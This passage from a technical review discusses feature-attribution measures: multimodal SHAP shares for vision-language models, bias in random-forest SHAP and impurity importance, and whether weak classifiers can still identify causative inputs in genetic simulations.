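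The easier test used 1,500 samples from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and paired each image with either its own caption or a random one. The harder test was VALSE, a benchmark of foils, which are captions changed by a word or phrase so that they no longer fit the image. A foil may state the wrong number of objects or swap who is doing what to whom. The table averages the results over eleven foil tests, including one from an older dataset of altered nouns. Pairwise ranking accuracy is the share of images for which the true caption scores higher than the foil. It resembles AUC but compares only captions for the same image. Chance is 50% in both accuracy columns.

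| Model | Pairwise ranking accuracy | Classification accuracy | T-SHAP on true captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.0% | not measured | 50.7% |
| LXMERT | 59.6% | 53.4% | 41.9% |
| ALBEF, image retrieval (MSCOCO) | 73.6% | 57.6% | 60.9% |
| ALBEF, image retrieval (Flickr30k) | 72.1% | 55.5% | 60.6% |
| ALBEF, referring expressions | 66.0% | 54.8% | 56.0% |
| ALBEF, question answering | 50.7% | 51.1% | 62.4% |

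All five models with a reported classification accuracy are fairly close to chance on that measure. The ranking column shows that several of them can nevertheless distinguish a caption from its foil, which a classification threshold of one half hides. The gap between classification and ranking accuracy was even wider on captions made from questions and answers in the GQA dataset. There, the first retrieval variant accepted only 13.1% of the true captions and rejected 99.7% of the random ones, a classification accuracy of 56.4%, but ranked the true caption higher in 83.6% of pairs.

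The T-SHAP column contradicted a common assumption at the time, that all vision-language models lean on the same modality. On these captions, CLIP was balanced, LXMERT leaned towards the image and ALBEF leaned towards the text. These preferences could change with the caption. On MSCOCO, LXMERT leaned towards the image when the caption matched it (T-SHAP of 35.5%) but towards the text when the caption was random (62.8%).

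Parcalabescu and Frank also concluded that Gat and colleagues were wrong to find that LXMERT relies more on text. They based this on LXMERT's T-SHAP of 41.9% on VALSE, but Gat and colleagues tested question answering. On question answering, LXMERT's T-SHAP was 51.5%, and on the questions in GQA it was 57.8%. LXMERT's two perceptual scores add up to 74.07, of which text accounts for 41.56, or 56%. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from comparing different tasks.

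T-SHAP changed little when accuracy fell. Between two counting tests, the foils switched to small numbers, which models prefer because they are common in training. LXMERT's ranking accuracy dropped from 69.2% to 42.6%, while its T-SHAP fell only from 47.3% to 46.4%. Across individual samples, the correlation between accuracy and T-SHAP was about 0.02 for most models and tests. Parcalabescu and Frank take this as support for their measure, since it shows that T-SHAP and accuracy measure different things. The support is weak because a random number would also be uncorrelated with accuracy. LXMERT's large shift in T-SHAP between matching and random captions is better evidence that the measure reflects something about how the model processes its input.

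### A model that gives every caption the same answer

The ALBEF variant for question answering failed as a classifier on VALSE because it labelled every caption, true or foil, as a foil in all eleven tests. Its average T-SHAP was 62.4%, the highest of the six models. Parcalabescu and Frank present this as an advantage of a performance-agnostic measure, which can be computed even when a model fails its task and, in their view, can still be indicative.

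The 62.4% does show that hiding words and patches sometimes changes the probability of a match, because otherwise every Shapley value would be zero and the share would be undefined. But the changes may be tiny. Text and image contributions of 0.6 and 0.4 give a T-SHAP of 60%, and so do contributions of 0.006 and 0.004, though in the second case the text and image hardly affect the output. Publishing the total, $\Phi_T+\Phi_I$, next to the share would distinguish the two cases.

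The changes may also appear only when parts of the input are hidden. Each Shapley value comes from comparing partly masked inputs. A model's output probability could change greatly when half of a photograph is blacked out, yet be nearly the same for every intact photograph. T-SHAP therefore cannot show that the model's output differs between real captions.

Ranking accuracy can show this because it uses intact pairs. The model's average of 50.7% looks like guessing, but individual tests ranged from 23.2% on the counting test with small-number foils to 67.2% on altered nouns. Accuracy on MSCOCO was 33.4%, and with 1,500 samples, guessing would almost never produce a figure that far below 50%. One explanation is that the output still depends on whether a caption fits but has the relationship backwards, as in the reversed world of the coin example. Ties could also explain the low score. A pair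 counts as correct only if the true caption has the higher probability, so a model that often gives both captions the same extreme probability would score below 50% even if it didn't have the relationship backwards.

The same variant also failed in the opposite direction. On the MSCOCO pairs and the captions made from question-answering datasets, it accepted nearly every caption, true or random, instead of rejecting them all. This might be because the final matching layer no longer suits the retrained network beneath it and could default to either answer, or because the two evaluations coded the classes differently. Whatever the cause, the variant's classifications contain no information about which captions are true.

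Comparing the variants gives firmer evidence than the 62.4% alone. The question-answering and referring-expression variants have the same architecture and pretraining, and they received the same captions with the same masks. T-SHAP was 4.2 to 11.3 points higher for the question-answering variant in all eleven VALSE tests. Further training on question answering therefore seems to have left the matching output relatively more dependent on text than further training on referring expressions did. The difference nearly disappeared on captions made from the question-answering data, where the two shares were 58.2% and 57.8%.

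These shares don't identify the model that failed. The most successful variant on VALSE had a T-SHAP of 60.9%, only 1.5 points lower than the failed model's. The change in T-SHAP between true and random captions doesn't identify it either, although a failed model might be expected to process both alike. On MSCOCO, the failed model's T-SHAP barely changed, from 64.1% to 62.8%, but the referring-expression variant's also changed by only 2.3 points, and that variant ranked 99.7% of the pairs correctly.

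The question-answering variant had learned something, because it answered 76.0% of questions correctly in its own task, where its T-SHAP was 66.7%. An analyst who had seen only the 62.4% share could not have inferred this, since a network that never learned to answer questions could have the same share.

Individual Shapley values can reveal more than the share. In one example, the true caption mentions a phone and the foil replaces it with a keyboard. LXMERT gave the foil a 99.4% probability of matching, almost the same as the 99.5% for the true caption, and the word "keyboard" raised the foil's probability. The first ALBEF retrieval variant also wrongly accepted the foil, but "keyboard" lowered the probability, as it should. Accuracy misses this kind of partial success, and so does T-SHAP, because it drops the signs of the Shapley values. However, this is one photograph that Parcalabescu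 and Frank selected, and interpreting it requires knowing which word is false.

### Masks and patches

The shares depend on how the analyst hides parts of the input. LXMERT and ALBEF were pretrained to predict masked words, so text with a masked word resembles their training data. A photograph with black squares may resemble it much less, and part of the change in output may come from the squares themselves rather than from the loss of what they cover. Accuracy-based measures have the same problem. LXMERT's accuracy on question answering was 8% when Parcalabescu and Frank deleted the text, but 27.41% when Gat and colleagues shuffled the questions. Shuffling still gives the model a real question, which may by chance be of the right kind.

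The number of patches matters because MM-SHAP adds up the absolute values of contributions. If the left half of a region contributes +0.2 and the right half -0.1, two patches add 0.3 to the image total. A single patch covering both might contribute +0.1, and so add only 0.1. Cutting the image more finely can therefore raise V-SHAP even if the model stays the same. Parcalabescu and Frank limit this effect by matching the number of patches to the length of the text, but the resulting balance is a convention, as is the 50% baseline they use to judge whether a model is textual or visual. An untrained copy of each model would give a more meaningful baseline.

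Estimating Shapley values from about 81 subsets adds a related error. A word with no effect will usually get a small positive or negative estimate by chance. These errors cancel in an average of signed values, but each one increases a sum of absolute values. If the estimates were only noise of equal size, T-SHAP would equal the text's share of the players, which is 60% for 24 words and 16 patches. Parcalabescu and Frank found that sampling more subsets had very little effect on whole-dataset averages, which suggests that the error was small for the models they tested.

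An attribution can give substantial credit to data the model never received. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, studied a model that predicts whether mild cognitive impairment will develop into Alzheimer's disease within three years. He took 307 patients with complete records, hid up to four expensive types of data, such as brain scans for amyloid, and filled the gaps in five different ways. The hidden modalities received between 12% and 23% of the total size of the Shapley values, and between 28% and 45% when all four were missing. This ratio has the same form as T-SHAP, and the results show that a sizeable share need not reflect any information about the case. They do not estimate the error in MM-SHAP, which explains intact inputs and uses fillers only for comparison. An earlier clinical study by Gapp and colleagues measured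 modality contributions by hiding inputs in models that combine images with text or tables. According to Kamalov, it covered only patients with complete data, so the problem could not arise.

The six models in the MM-SHAP study date from 2019 to 2021. The study left out decoder-only models, which generate text one token at a time and underlie most current assistants. The six models' individual percentages are weak evidence about decoder-only models, but the calculation applies to any model whose output can be recomputed with parts of the input hidden.

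### Studies that still divide accuracy

Many researchers have kept accuracy as the quantity to divide. Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, treated whole modalities as players and accuracy as the payout, then divided each Shapley value by the model's accuracy. For two modalities, the scores add up to

$$\frac{V(\text{both}) - V(\text{neither})}{V(\text{both})}$$

where $V$ is accuracy and $V(\text{neither})$ is the accuracy of always choosing the most common class. As with SAGE, the scores of a model that does no better than this sum to zero. Hu and colleagues also noticed that the perceptual score mixes two kinds of swap, with a case of the same class and with a case of a different class, whose effects can cancel. They recommended reporting the two separately.

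The choice of payout has large consequences in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026), which tested ten models that process video, audio and text, including Gemini 2.5. In each of its 255 questions, all three modalities first represent the same thing, such as a barking dog, and the test then replaces one, two or all three with something else. Al Nazi and colleagues used accuracy as the payout and divided it among the intact modalities. Text had the largest Shapley value in every model, while audio had a negative value in seven of the ten, and they concluded that audio is actively detrimental in most models.

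The negative values have another possible source. The correct response is almost always to decline to answer when all three modalities have been replaced, but usually to answer from the audio when only the audio is intact. Averaged over the models, accuracy was roughly 50% with nothing intact and 36.4% with only the audio intact. A model that declines whenever its inputs disagree is usually right when nothing is intact and usually wrong when only the audio is, so restoring the audio lowers its accuracy and gives audio a negative contribution. This can happen even if the sound does not mislead the model, because restoring the audio changes which response counts as correct. A performance-agnostic measure would avoid this problem, but it could not show whether audio helps.

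Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same approach in *EmoMM* to study emotion recognition from text, voice and video. When all three modalities expressed the same emotion as the overall label, video accounted for 33.3% of the total contribution to accuracy. When at least one modality conflicted with the label, video's share fell to 20.8%. Sun and colleagues describe this as models marginalising the video, but video's contribution to accuracy could also fall if the models used it as much as before and it had become less reliable. There is some sign of this, since accuracy from video alone fell by 16.0 points in the conflicting cases, compared with 10.4 for text and 9.8 for voice.

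Further evidence from Sun and colleagues makes the original interpretation more plausible. The models gave each piece of video much less attention than each piece of text or audio, a measurement that doesn't depend on the labels. When Sun and colleagues masked the background and left only the person visible, the contribution of video to the final prediction changed from negative to positive. The video had contained useful information that the models were not extracting, and establishing this required both the label-free measurement and the change in accuracy.

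In *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026) divide the reduction in prediction loss among modalities, but they train a separate predictor for every subset of modalities, much as ShapAUC does for single inputs. With ideal predictors, adding a modality can never increase the expected loss, so no modality has a negative value on average. They also give each value an uncertainty interval. Because the predictors are trained separately, even a clearly positive value does not show that an existing model uses the modality.

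## Does a large attribution show that a model has learned something real?

The vision-language models that failed their tasks had at least trained on images and texts that belonged together. In *Feature Importance*, a chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar trained a support vector machine on data with nothing to learn. He generated 200 cases, each with 50 random inputs and a numerical outcome unrelated to any of them. A support vector machine bases its prediction for a new case on the case's similarity to the training cases. This one memorised much of its training data. Its mean absolute error was 0.29 on the training cases and 0.82 on new ones, slightly worse than the 0.78 from always predicting the mean.

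Molnar then calculated permutation importance by dividing the error after shuffling an input by the error before, so a ratio of 1 means no effect. On the training data, many inputs had ratios well above 1, and the highest was 1.21, for an input labelled X42. On new data, the ratios were close to 1, and X42's was 1.04. The ratios exaggerate the difference between the two datasets because the training error was so small before shuffling. Shuffling X42 added about 0.06 to the error on the training data and about 0.03 on the new data. Even the 0.03 is due to chance because, as Dankers explains in *PFI*, a chapter on permutation importance, a ratio can differ from 1 only by chance when the outcome is unrelated to the inputs and the model has not trained on the cases.

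Molnar plotted this model's average output for each value of X42, which showed that the output depended on X42, but he did not calculate SHAP values. The errors give a rough idea of what SHAP would have found, because the SHAP values of a case add up to the output minus the average output. If the outputs for new cases vary with a standard deviation of $s$ and are unrelated to the outcome, whose standard deviation is 1, they raise the error by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+s^2}$. An increase from 0.78 to 0.82 corresponds to an $s$ of about 0.3. The outputs must vary more on the training cases. The outcomes there are about 0.8 from zero on average, and the outputs are within 0.29 of them on average, so the outputs must be at least 0.5 from zero on average. SHAP would therefore have distributed substantial credit among 50 useless inputs, and more of it on the training cases than on new ones, because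 the training labels shaped the function most strongly around the training cases.

Permutation importance on the training data measures how much an input helps the model reproduce the answers it was trained on, while on new data it measures how much the input helps with cases the model has not trained on. SHAP measures neither of these, only how far the input moves the output.

In this early edition, Molnar left open which data to use for permutation importance. He suggested training data to find out what the model relies on and test data to find out what improves its predictions. *Permutation Importance*, from the documentation of the Python library ELI5, makes the same distinction. A later edition of Molnar's chapter recommends unseen data for permutation importance, and SHAP or a similar label-free measure to find out which inputs the model uses. The later advice is better, because importance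 computed on training data mixes the model's dependence on an input with its success at memorising. But analysts often want to train the final model on all their data, which leaves no unseen cases, and cross-validation would calculate the importances for models slightly different from the final one.

Overfitting distorts the ranking of inputs less when the labels depend on those inputs. Dankers trained gradient boosting models, which add up many small decision trees, on labels generated from four inputs with weights of 2, 3, 1 and 4. In a well-tuned model, the importance ratios ranged from 1 to 2.4 on test data and from 1.1 to 4 on training data. Deliberate overfitting made the training range much wider but barely changed the test range. In both models, the ratios put the inputs in the correct order on both training and test data. Training importance therefore exaggerated how useful the inputs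 were but kept their order, whereas Molnar's experiment had no correct order to keep.

### Random forests with no signal

Importance measures for random forests can give credit to inputs that are unrelated to the label. In *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, Loecher (2023) used a simulation design that Strobl and colleagues published in 2007. It has 120 cases, a two-class label and five inputs. $X_1$ is continuous, and $X_2$ to $X_5$ have 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the null version, the inputs and the label are all independent of one another. Loecher fitted a forest of 400 trees and repeated the simulation 100 times. Since no input was informative, a measure of real relationships should have scored all five alike. Instead, impurity importance strongly favoured the inputs with many possible values, and mean absolute SHAP did so to a lesser extent.

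Impurity importance is the default measure in most random forest software. The impurity of a group of cases measures how mixed their labels are, for example by their variance. A tree starts with all its training cases in one group and splits them into two purer groups using a question such as "is $X_5$ below 7?". Each new group is split in the same way until the groups are very small or pure. The final groups are called leaves, and the tree's output for a case is the average training label in its leaf. Each split reduces the impurity, and this reduction is weighted by the share of cases the split affects. The impurity importance of an input is the sum of these weighted reductions over all the splits that use it, averaged over the trees.

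The bias begins with the number of possible splits. If the tree divides inputs at a threshold, an input with two categories offers one split, an input with 20 categories offers 19, and a continuous input with 120 different values offers 119. Suppose that any single split on noise has a 5% chance of looking useful. If 19 such splits were independent, the chance that at least one looked useful would be 62%. The splits overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Because the tree picks the split that looks best, inputs with many values have an advantage. The tree can also split on them repeatedly. It can use $X_2$ only once on a branch, because every case in each resulting group has the same value of $X_2$, but it can split on $X_5$ many times.

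Depth then adds to the credit. A split can never raise the weighted impurity, so it can never lower an input's importance. Imagine a tree that splits 120 randomly labelled cases at random until each case has its own leaf. It needs 119 splits, and each removes on average 1/119 of the original variance, whether it is near the top or the bottom. Together the splits remove all the variance, and noise gets the credit. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* that when all inputs are noise and the tree is fully grown, the importances add up to the variance of the labels. A tree that had found a perfect rule would have the same total.

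Li and colleagues also proved a limit on the expected credit that noise inputs can receive in a tree, under assumptions that include noise inputs being independent of the relevant ones:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{total importance of noise inputs}] \le C\,\frac{d\,\log(np)}{m}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases, $p$ the number of inputs, $d$ the maximum depth of the tree, $m$ the smallest number of cases allowed in a leaf, and $C$ a constant. Deep trees with small leaves can assign the most spurious importance. In a simulation with 200 cases, raising the minimum leaf size from 1 to 50 sharply reduced the importance of the noise inputs.

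SHAP has the same problem because it explains the outputs of the leaves. A leaf with a single training case outputs that case's label, 0 or 1, even if that label was random. The SHAP values of a new case that reaches the leaf must account for this output, and only inputs the tree has split on can have nonzero values. Averaging over hundreds of trees removes only some of the noise.

The bias can hide a real signal. In another version of the Strobl design, only $X_2$ affects the class, and the probability of the positive class is 0.35 in one category of $X_2$ and 0.65 in the other. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, found that impurity importance ranked $X_2$ last on average, while SHAP separated it from the noise moderately well. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023) reports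 a similar simulation in which only impurity importance failed to identify the informative input. The trees had split on that input least.

The same effect appears in real data. Loecher trained a forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID, an arbitrary number. For one passenger, the ID had the second-largest SHAP value and ticket class only the fourth. Scrambling the IDs barely changed the spread of their SHAP values, which is strong evidence that the original IDs carried no information about survival. The ID's permutation importance was almost zero when measured on the out-of-bag cases, those left out of a tree's training sample.

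### Bringing the labels back

Li and colleagues corrected impurity importance by rewriting it. As a case moves down a tree, the average training label of its group changes at every split. Let $f_k(x_i)$ be the sum of the changes for case $i$ at the splits that use input $k$. The input's impurity importance in a tree with $n$ training cases is then

$$\text{importance}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_k(x_i)\,y_i$$

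where $y_i$ is the label. The changes add up to zero over the training cases, so this is the covariance between the input's contribution and the label.

Suppose a noise input happens to divide four training cases perfectly, with the labels 1 and 1 on one side and 0 and 0 on the other. The split moves the average label from 0.5 to 1 on the first side and 0 on the second, so the contributions are +0.5, +0.5, -0.5 and -0.5. Multiplying each contribution by its label and averaging gives 0.25, the whole variance of the labels. On new cases, half the labels on each side are 1 on average, so the products average zero. The average absolute contribution is still 0.5, and in a tree with only this split it equals the mean absolute SHAP value.

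The correction, called MDI-oob, applies the formula to each tree's out-of-bag cases. It depends on comparing what the tree learned from its training labels with labels that were not used to train it. Recalculating the impurity reductions from the out-of-bag labels alone doesn't work, because any split still reduces impurity among those labels or leaves it unchanged, so noise features again receive importance.

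Loecher applied the same idea to SHAP. Calculating SHAP values only on out-of-bag cases was not enough to remove the credit for passenger IDs, but multiplying each value by the case's label before averaging was. When the inputs are independent, SHAP values average zero, so the average of this product is exactly half the average of $(2y-1)\phi$, the quantity that turns SHAP values into contributions to accuracy when the output is a class. Multiplying by the label therefore turns a performance-agnostic measure into a performance-dependent one.

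Loecher's later method, shrunk SHAP, uses fresh labels less directly. It divides the data into two halves and trains a forest on each. Both forests then explain the cases in one half, which only one of them was trained on. For each input, Loecher fits a line through zero that predicts the out-of-sample SHAP values from the in-sample ones, and multiplies the in-sample values by the line's slope. If an input's effect comes from noise, the two forests have fitted different noise, so the slope is close to zero. In a simulation with 240 cases in which only $X_2$ mattered, the in-sample values explained 91% of the variance of the out-of-sample values for $X_2$ and at most 5% for each of the other inputs. A version that needs less computation gets both sets of values from one forest, using each tree's training and out-of-bag cases.

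This method never compares a prediction with a correct answer, but it needs a second set of labels to train the second forest. Randomising the labels in one half of the data would destroy the agreement. The method tests whether an effect recurs in another sample, while MDI-oob tests whether the effect goes in the same direction as new labels.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, propose a method that requires neither new labels nor retraining. They keep the structure of the tree and ask how its SHAP values could change if a few imaginary cases with unknown labels joined the leaves. If a leaf has $N$ training cases, of which $n$ are positive, adding $m$ imaginary cases turns its output from $n/N$ into a range:

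$$\left[\frac{n}{N+m},\ \frac{n+m}{N+m}\right]$$

Adding one imaginary case changes the output of a leaf with a single positive case from 1 to a range of 0.5 to 1. A leaf with 20 positives among 60 cases gets a range of only 0.328 to 0.344. SHAP values are weighted sums of leaf outputs, so these ranges give each SHAP value an interval. The pessimistic version allocates the imaginary cases in the most damaging way, and Zhu and colleagues then take the smallest absolute value in the interval as the input's importance for the case being explained. This removes most of an input's importance when that importance depends on very small leaves.

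The method relies on the training counts stored in the leaves. These contain more information than the model's outputs, because an output of 1 could come from one case or from fifty. But they can't show whether the pattern would hold in new data, and Zhu and colleagues say the result is not an out-of-sample validation score. In larger leaves, the intervals can also be too narrow to cover the noise. With 50 cases and random labels, the share of positives has a standard deviation of about 0.07, while two imaginary cases produce a range only 0.04 wide. Interval length still reflects instability. In random forests on four datasets, it had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.92 with how much the SHAP values varied over 100 retrainings. For single trees, the correlation was 0.36 to 0.57.

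All three groups ran nearly the same test of whether a measure can separate informative inputs from noise. The test has 50 inputs, each with 2 to 51 possible values, and five of the first ten affect the label. The AUC in the table below is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen informative input above a randomly chosen noise input, not the AUC of the model.

| Importance measure | Li and colleagues | Loecher | Zhu and colleagues |
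|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.12 | 0.10 | – |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.65 | – |
| SHAP | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| SHAP on out-of-bag cases | – | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| MDI-oob | 0.76 | – | – |
| Shrunk SHAP | – | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Interval-valued SHAP, pessimistic | – | – | 0.83 |

Impurity importance ranks the inputs almost backwards because the informative ones have few values. Li and colleagues' figures are for trees with leaves as small as one case. With at least 100 cases per leaf, the AUC rose from 0.12 to 0.63 for impurity importance and from 0.55 to 0.68 for SHAP, as expected if small leaves caused the poor rankings. Permutation importance did poorly even though it used held-out labels. Li and colleagues attribute this to the forest's low accuracy, which meant that shuffling a relevant input had about the same effect as shuffling a noise input.

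In the last two columns, shrunk SHAP is the best method in Loecher's test but worse than ordinary SHAP in the test by Zhu and colleagues. Leaf size may be part of the reason. Loecher allowed leaves with a single case, whereas Zhu and colleagues chose minimum sizes of 5, 10 or 20 in their main experiments. If they also used those minimums in this test, there was less spurious credit to remove. Their averages come from only five repetitions, compared with Loecher's 100, so the gain of 0.01 from the pessimistic intervals is weak evidence of an improvement.

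### Two readings of the same attribution

Loecher calls the preference for inputs with many values a bias only when the analyst wants to learn about relationships in the data. For someone who wants to understand the forest, it is a true effect, since the trees do split on those inputs more often and nearer the top. On this reading, SHAP correctly shows that the Titanic forest used passenger IDs, and the error is in the forest. An engineer who wants to know why the model gave a passenger a low chance of survival therefore needs the uncorrected value, though it would mislead a historian who wants to know what affected survival.

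When a model has fitted noise, one number can't both account for its output and show whether an input is informative. If a forest trained on random labels gives different cases different outputs, some inputs must receive credit for the differences, even though every input is noise. If all the values are shrunk towards zero, they no longer add up to the difference between the output and the average. Loecher optionally restores the sum by multiplying a case's shrunk values by a common factor. This works when there is at least one informative input to receive the credit. When there is none, all the slopes are near zero, the factor can become very large, and the rescaled values again credit noise for the output.

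The word "learned" has the same ambiguity. Molnar writes that the support vector machine "has learned to use this feature" (X42), but puts "learns" in quotation marks when he describes overfitting. In one sense, the model did learn to use X42, because training on those 200 outcomes made its output depend on X42. Another set of random outcomes would probably have ranked a different input first. But the model learned nothing about the outcome, because the outcomes were random. "Fitted" is a better word for the first sense, and it also applies to neural networks that memorise random labels. That leaves "learned" for regularities in the distribution that the training cases came from.

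A large attribution supports the claim that a model has fitted something. How strongly it supports the claim that the model has learned something real depends on how large an attribution the same training procedure would give to noise, which analysts can estimate by training on shuffled labels. For a deep forest trained on 120 cases, attributions to noise are considerable and differ between inputs, so a SHAP value that would be unusually large for $X_2$ may be ordinary for $X_5$.

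Agreement between models trained on separate samples is better evidence than a large attribution, and it doesn't require either model to be accurate. Two forests could give an input nearly the same SHAP values case by case and still both score at chance on a later test set, perhaps because the relationship they found doesn't hold there. Accidents of individual training cases would be unlikely to explain such close agreement. It might still come from a quirk of the source of both samples, or from a tendency of the training method.

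## Can a weak classifier still point to the right inputs?

A simulation allows a more direct test than agreement between two models, because the researcher decides which inputs determine the label and can check whether those inputs receive the largest attributions. Mapstone, Handl and Talavera (2026) ran such a test in *Machine Learning approaches for the detection of disease-causing variants in whole-genome data* and found that models with modest scores could still rank disease-causing genes highly. The models' inputs were gene copy numbers. People normally have two copies of a gene, one from each parent, and a copy number variant is a deletion or duplication that changes that number.

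Each simulated person had between one and four copies of each of 1,000 genes. A few causative genes determined who was ill, under five kinds of rule. In the rule called A2, a variant in either of two genes causes the disease. In C12, the disease requires a variant in at least one gene from each of two sets of six. The datasets had between 50 and 10,000 people, a fifth of them ill. Mapstone and colleagues trained a decision tree, a random forest, a small neural network and a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a coefficient and turns the sum into a probability. They trained the neural network and the logistic regression with and without L1 regularisation, a penalty that pushes the coefficients of unhelpful inputs to zero.

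They measured classification by AUC on a held-out fifth of the data. To measure how well a model's attributions identified the causative genes, they retrained the model on the whole dataset, ranked the genes by attribution and calculated Hits@K, the share of the top $K$ genes that were causative. They set $K$ to the number of causative genes and did not count genes with an attribution of zero as hits. If 20 genes are causative and 12 of them are in the top 20, Hits@K is 60%. A random ranking would average 2% with 20 causative genes and 10% with 100, so the same Hits@K is further above chance when fewer genes are causative.

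Logistic regression coefficients often had the highest Hits@K, sometimes even when the model's AUC was not particularly high. The neural network usually classified better when the disease required a combination of variants. Mapstone and colleagues conclude that researchers looking for causes should not discard a model just because it classifies poorly.

### How close to chance the models were

A modest AUC can still be well above chance. The models came closest to chance in a second set of simulations, which used incomplete data. Illness in these simulations depended on how many working copies of a gene a person had. Variants can also change that number by disabling a copy or altering how strongly the cell uses it. When the models received only the copy numbers, their AUCs were mostly between 0.5 and 0.6. Some models still identified some of the causative genes under some of the rules, but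 this result is weaker than the one for complete data.

An AUC in this range may be close to the best possible for these datasets, which had 400 people, half of them ill. Under the A2 rule, the simulated frequencies imply that only about 15% of ill people have a copy number variant in a causative gene, because other kinds of variant cause the rest of the cases. A model based on both causative genes would identify that 15% and almost nobody healthy, but it couldn't distinguish the other ill people from the healthy ones, so its AUC would be only about 0.57. The causative genes would be much easier to identify than the patients, because each would have variants in about 15 of the 200 ill people and almost none of the healthy ones, while an ordinary gene would have variants in two or three of all 400.

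On real data, the models did no better than chance, and none had a test AUC above 0.5. Mapstone and colleagues used UK Biobank, a large database of genetic and health records, to try to distinguish 4,000 people with coronary artery disease from 4,000 controls. They also tried to identify people with a bicuspid aortic valve, a heart defect present from birth. They still examined the 100 most influential genes in the logistic regression for coronary disease and in another that separated bicuspid valves from age-related valve disease. Most had no known connection to the diseases. A few groups of genes did, including eight linked to coronary disease and heart attacks, but the researchers think this was probably luck.

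The two lists shared 32 genes, whereas random lists of 100 from the more than 7,000 genes in each comparison would share only one or two. The models were predicting different things, so this overlap differs from the agreement between separately trained models that counted as good evidence earlier. It more likely arises because some genes vary more often than others and so have more influence on any model fitted to the data. Mapstone and colleagues similarly attribute the overlap to the structure of the data.

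### Coefficients and SHAP values

The advantage of logistic regression may partly come from how Mapstone and colleagues calculated the attributions. Coefficients were available only for logistic regression, so they had to use SHAP for the other models. Because SHAP is slow to compute, they calculated it for at most 100 people per dataset. They caution that a larger sample might have improved the other models' rankings.

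The small sample matters most when variants are rare. In a logistic regression, a gene's SHAP value is close to zero for anyone with the usual two copies, however large its coefficient. In the copy-number-only simulations, an ordinary gene had a variant in 0.6% of people, so a random sample of 100 would contain no variant for about 55% of such genes. SHAP's bias towards noise inputs with many possible values is less of a concern here because every gene had the same four possible copy numbers.

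SHAP was not always worse than the coefficients, and in some scenarios the improvement clearly came from L1 regularisation. Mapstone and colleagues suggest that logistic regression with L1 might be better at finding causative genes, but say this needs more research. They also warn that their simulated diseases may be too simple, since none required variants in more than three genes, whereas real diseases may involve small contributions from many more.

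### Why finding an input can be easier than classifying

Logistic regression can find genes that act in combination because each gene is also associated with illness on its own. Under the C12 rule, a person becomes ill only if they have a variant in each of two sets of genes, so a variant in a single gene is harmless by itself. But with variants in 5% of genes, the chance of illness is about 26% for people with a variant in a given causative gene and 6% for people without one. A logistic regression on copy numbers can't represent the rule, so it classifies badly, but it can still pick up part of this difference. It misses the rest because deletions and duplications are equally harmful under C12 but push the coefficient in opposite directions.

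Geneticists know that markers strongly associated with a disease can still be poor at classifying who has it. In *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies*, Jakobsdottir, Gorin and colleagues (2009) describe two markers whose associations with prostate cancer had p-values of about $10^{-13}$ and $10^{-14}$, meaning that chance alone would almost never produce associations so strong. Yet a model using both markers had an AUC of only 0.56. A model using twelve markers for type 2 diabetes, with p-values as low as $10^{-34}$, reached 0.64.

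A single input with two equally common values is enough to show why. Suppose the label is positive in 47% of cases with the first value and 53% of cases with the second. The best possible model predicts a negative label for the first value and a positive one for the second, and is right 53% of the time. No amount of data can improve this, because the input says so little about any individual case. But data does make the difference between the two groups clearer. With 10,000 cases, 5,000 in each group, the standard error of the difference is

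$$\sqrt{\frac{0.47\times0.53}{5000}+\frac{0.53\times0.47}{5000}}\approx 0.01$$

The 6-point difference is therefore about six standard errors, which chance would almost never produce.

A classifier can lose most of this small advantage and still rank the right input first. Suppose we add 999 noise inputs, each also with two equally common values, and a linear classifier weights every input by the difference between the classes in the 10,000 training cases, measured in standard errors. The informative input gets a weight of about 6, while the largest noise weight is typically about 3.4. But each prediction sums all 1,000 weighted inputs, and the noise inputs together contribute far more variation than the informative one. The expected accuracy on new cases is therefore only about 50.4%, which a test on 10,000 cases could not distinguish from guessing, although the informative input would still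 almost always have the largest weight. Setting every weight below 4 to zero, much as L1 regularisation removes small coefficients, would usually restore the accuracy to 53%.

With only 1,000 training cases, the informative input's difference would be about 1.9 standard errors. We would expect nearly 60 noise inputs to exceed that, so the ranking would be as unhelpful as the predictions. Whether a weak classifier points to the right inputs depends on the strength of each input's effect, the number of cases and the number of noise inputs, none of which can be inferred from accuracy alone.

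### Low power and no benefit

A performance-dependent measure can also find the 53% input. Shuffling this input lowers the best model's expected accuracy from 0.53 to 0.50, so its permutation importance is 0.03. About half the cases keep the same value after a shuffle, so their predictions don't change. In the other half, the prediction flips, which raises or lowers each case's contribution to accuracy by one. The variance per case is therefore about 0.5, and the standard error with $n$ test cases is about $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. Averaging over many shuffles reduces the standard error to about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$.

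| Test cases | Expected importance | Standard error, one shuffle | Standard error, many shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, one shuffle detects this input about 38% of the time with 1,000 test cases and more than 99% of the time with 10,000. Repeating the shuffle helps a little, but only more test cases can remove the remaining uncertainty.

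An estimated importance close to zero can therefore mean that the input doesn't help the model, or that the test set is too small to show that it does. The standard error helps to distinguish these cases. An estimate of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.022 is compatible with a true importance of 0.03. The same estimate from 100,000 cases would have a standard error of about 0.002, which would rule out 0.03. The coin in the unrelated world has a true importance of exactly zero, so more cases would only narrow the range around zero.

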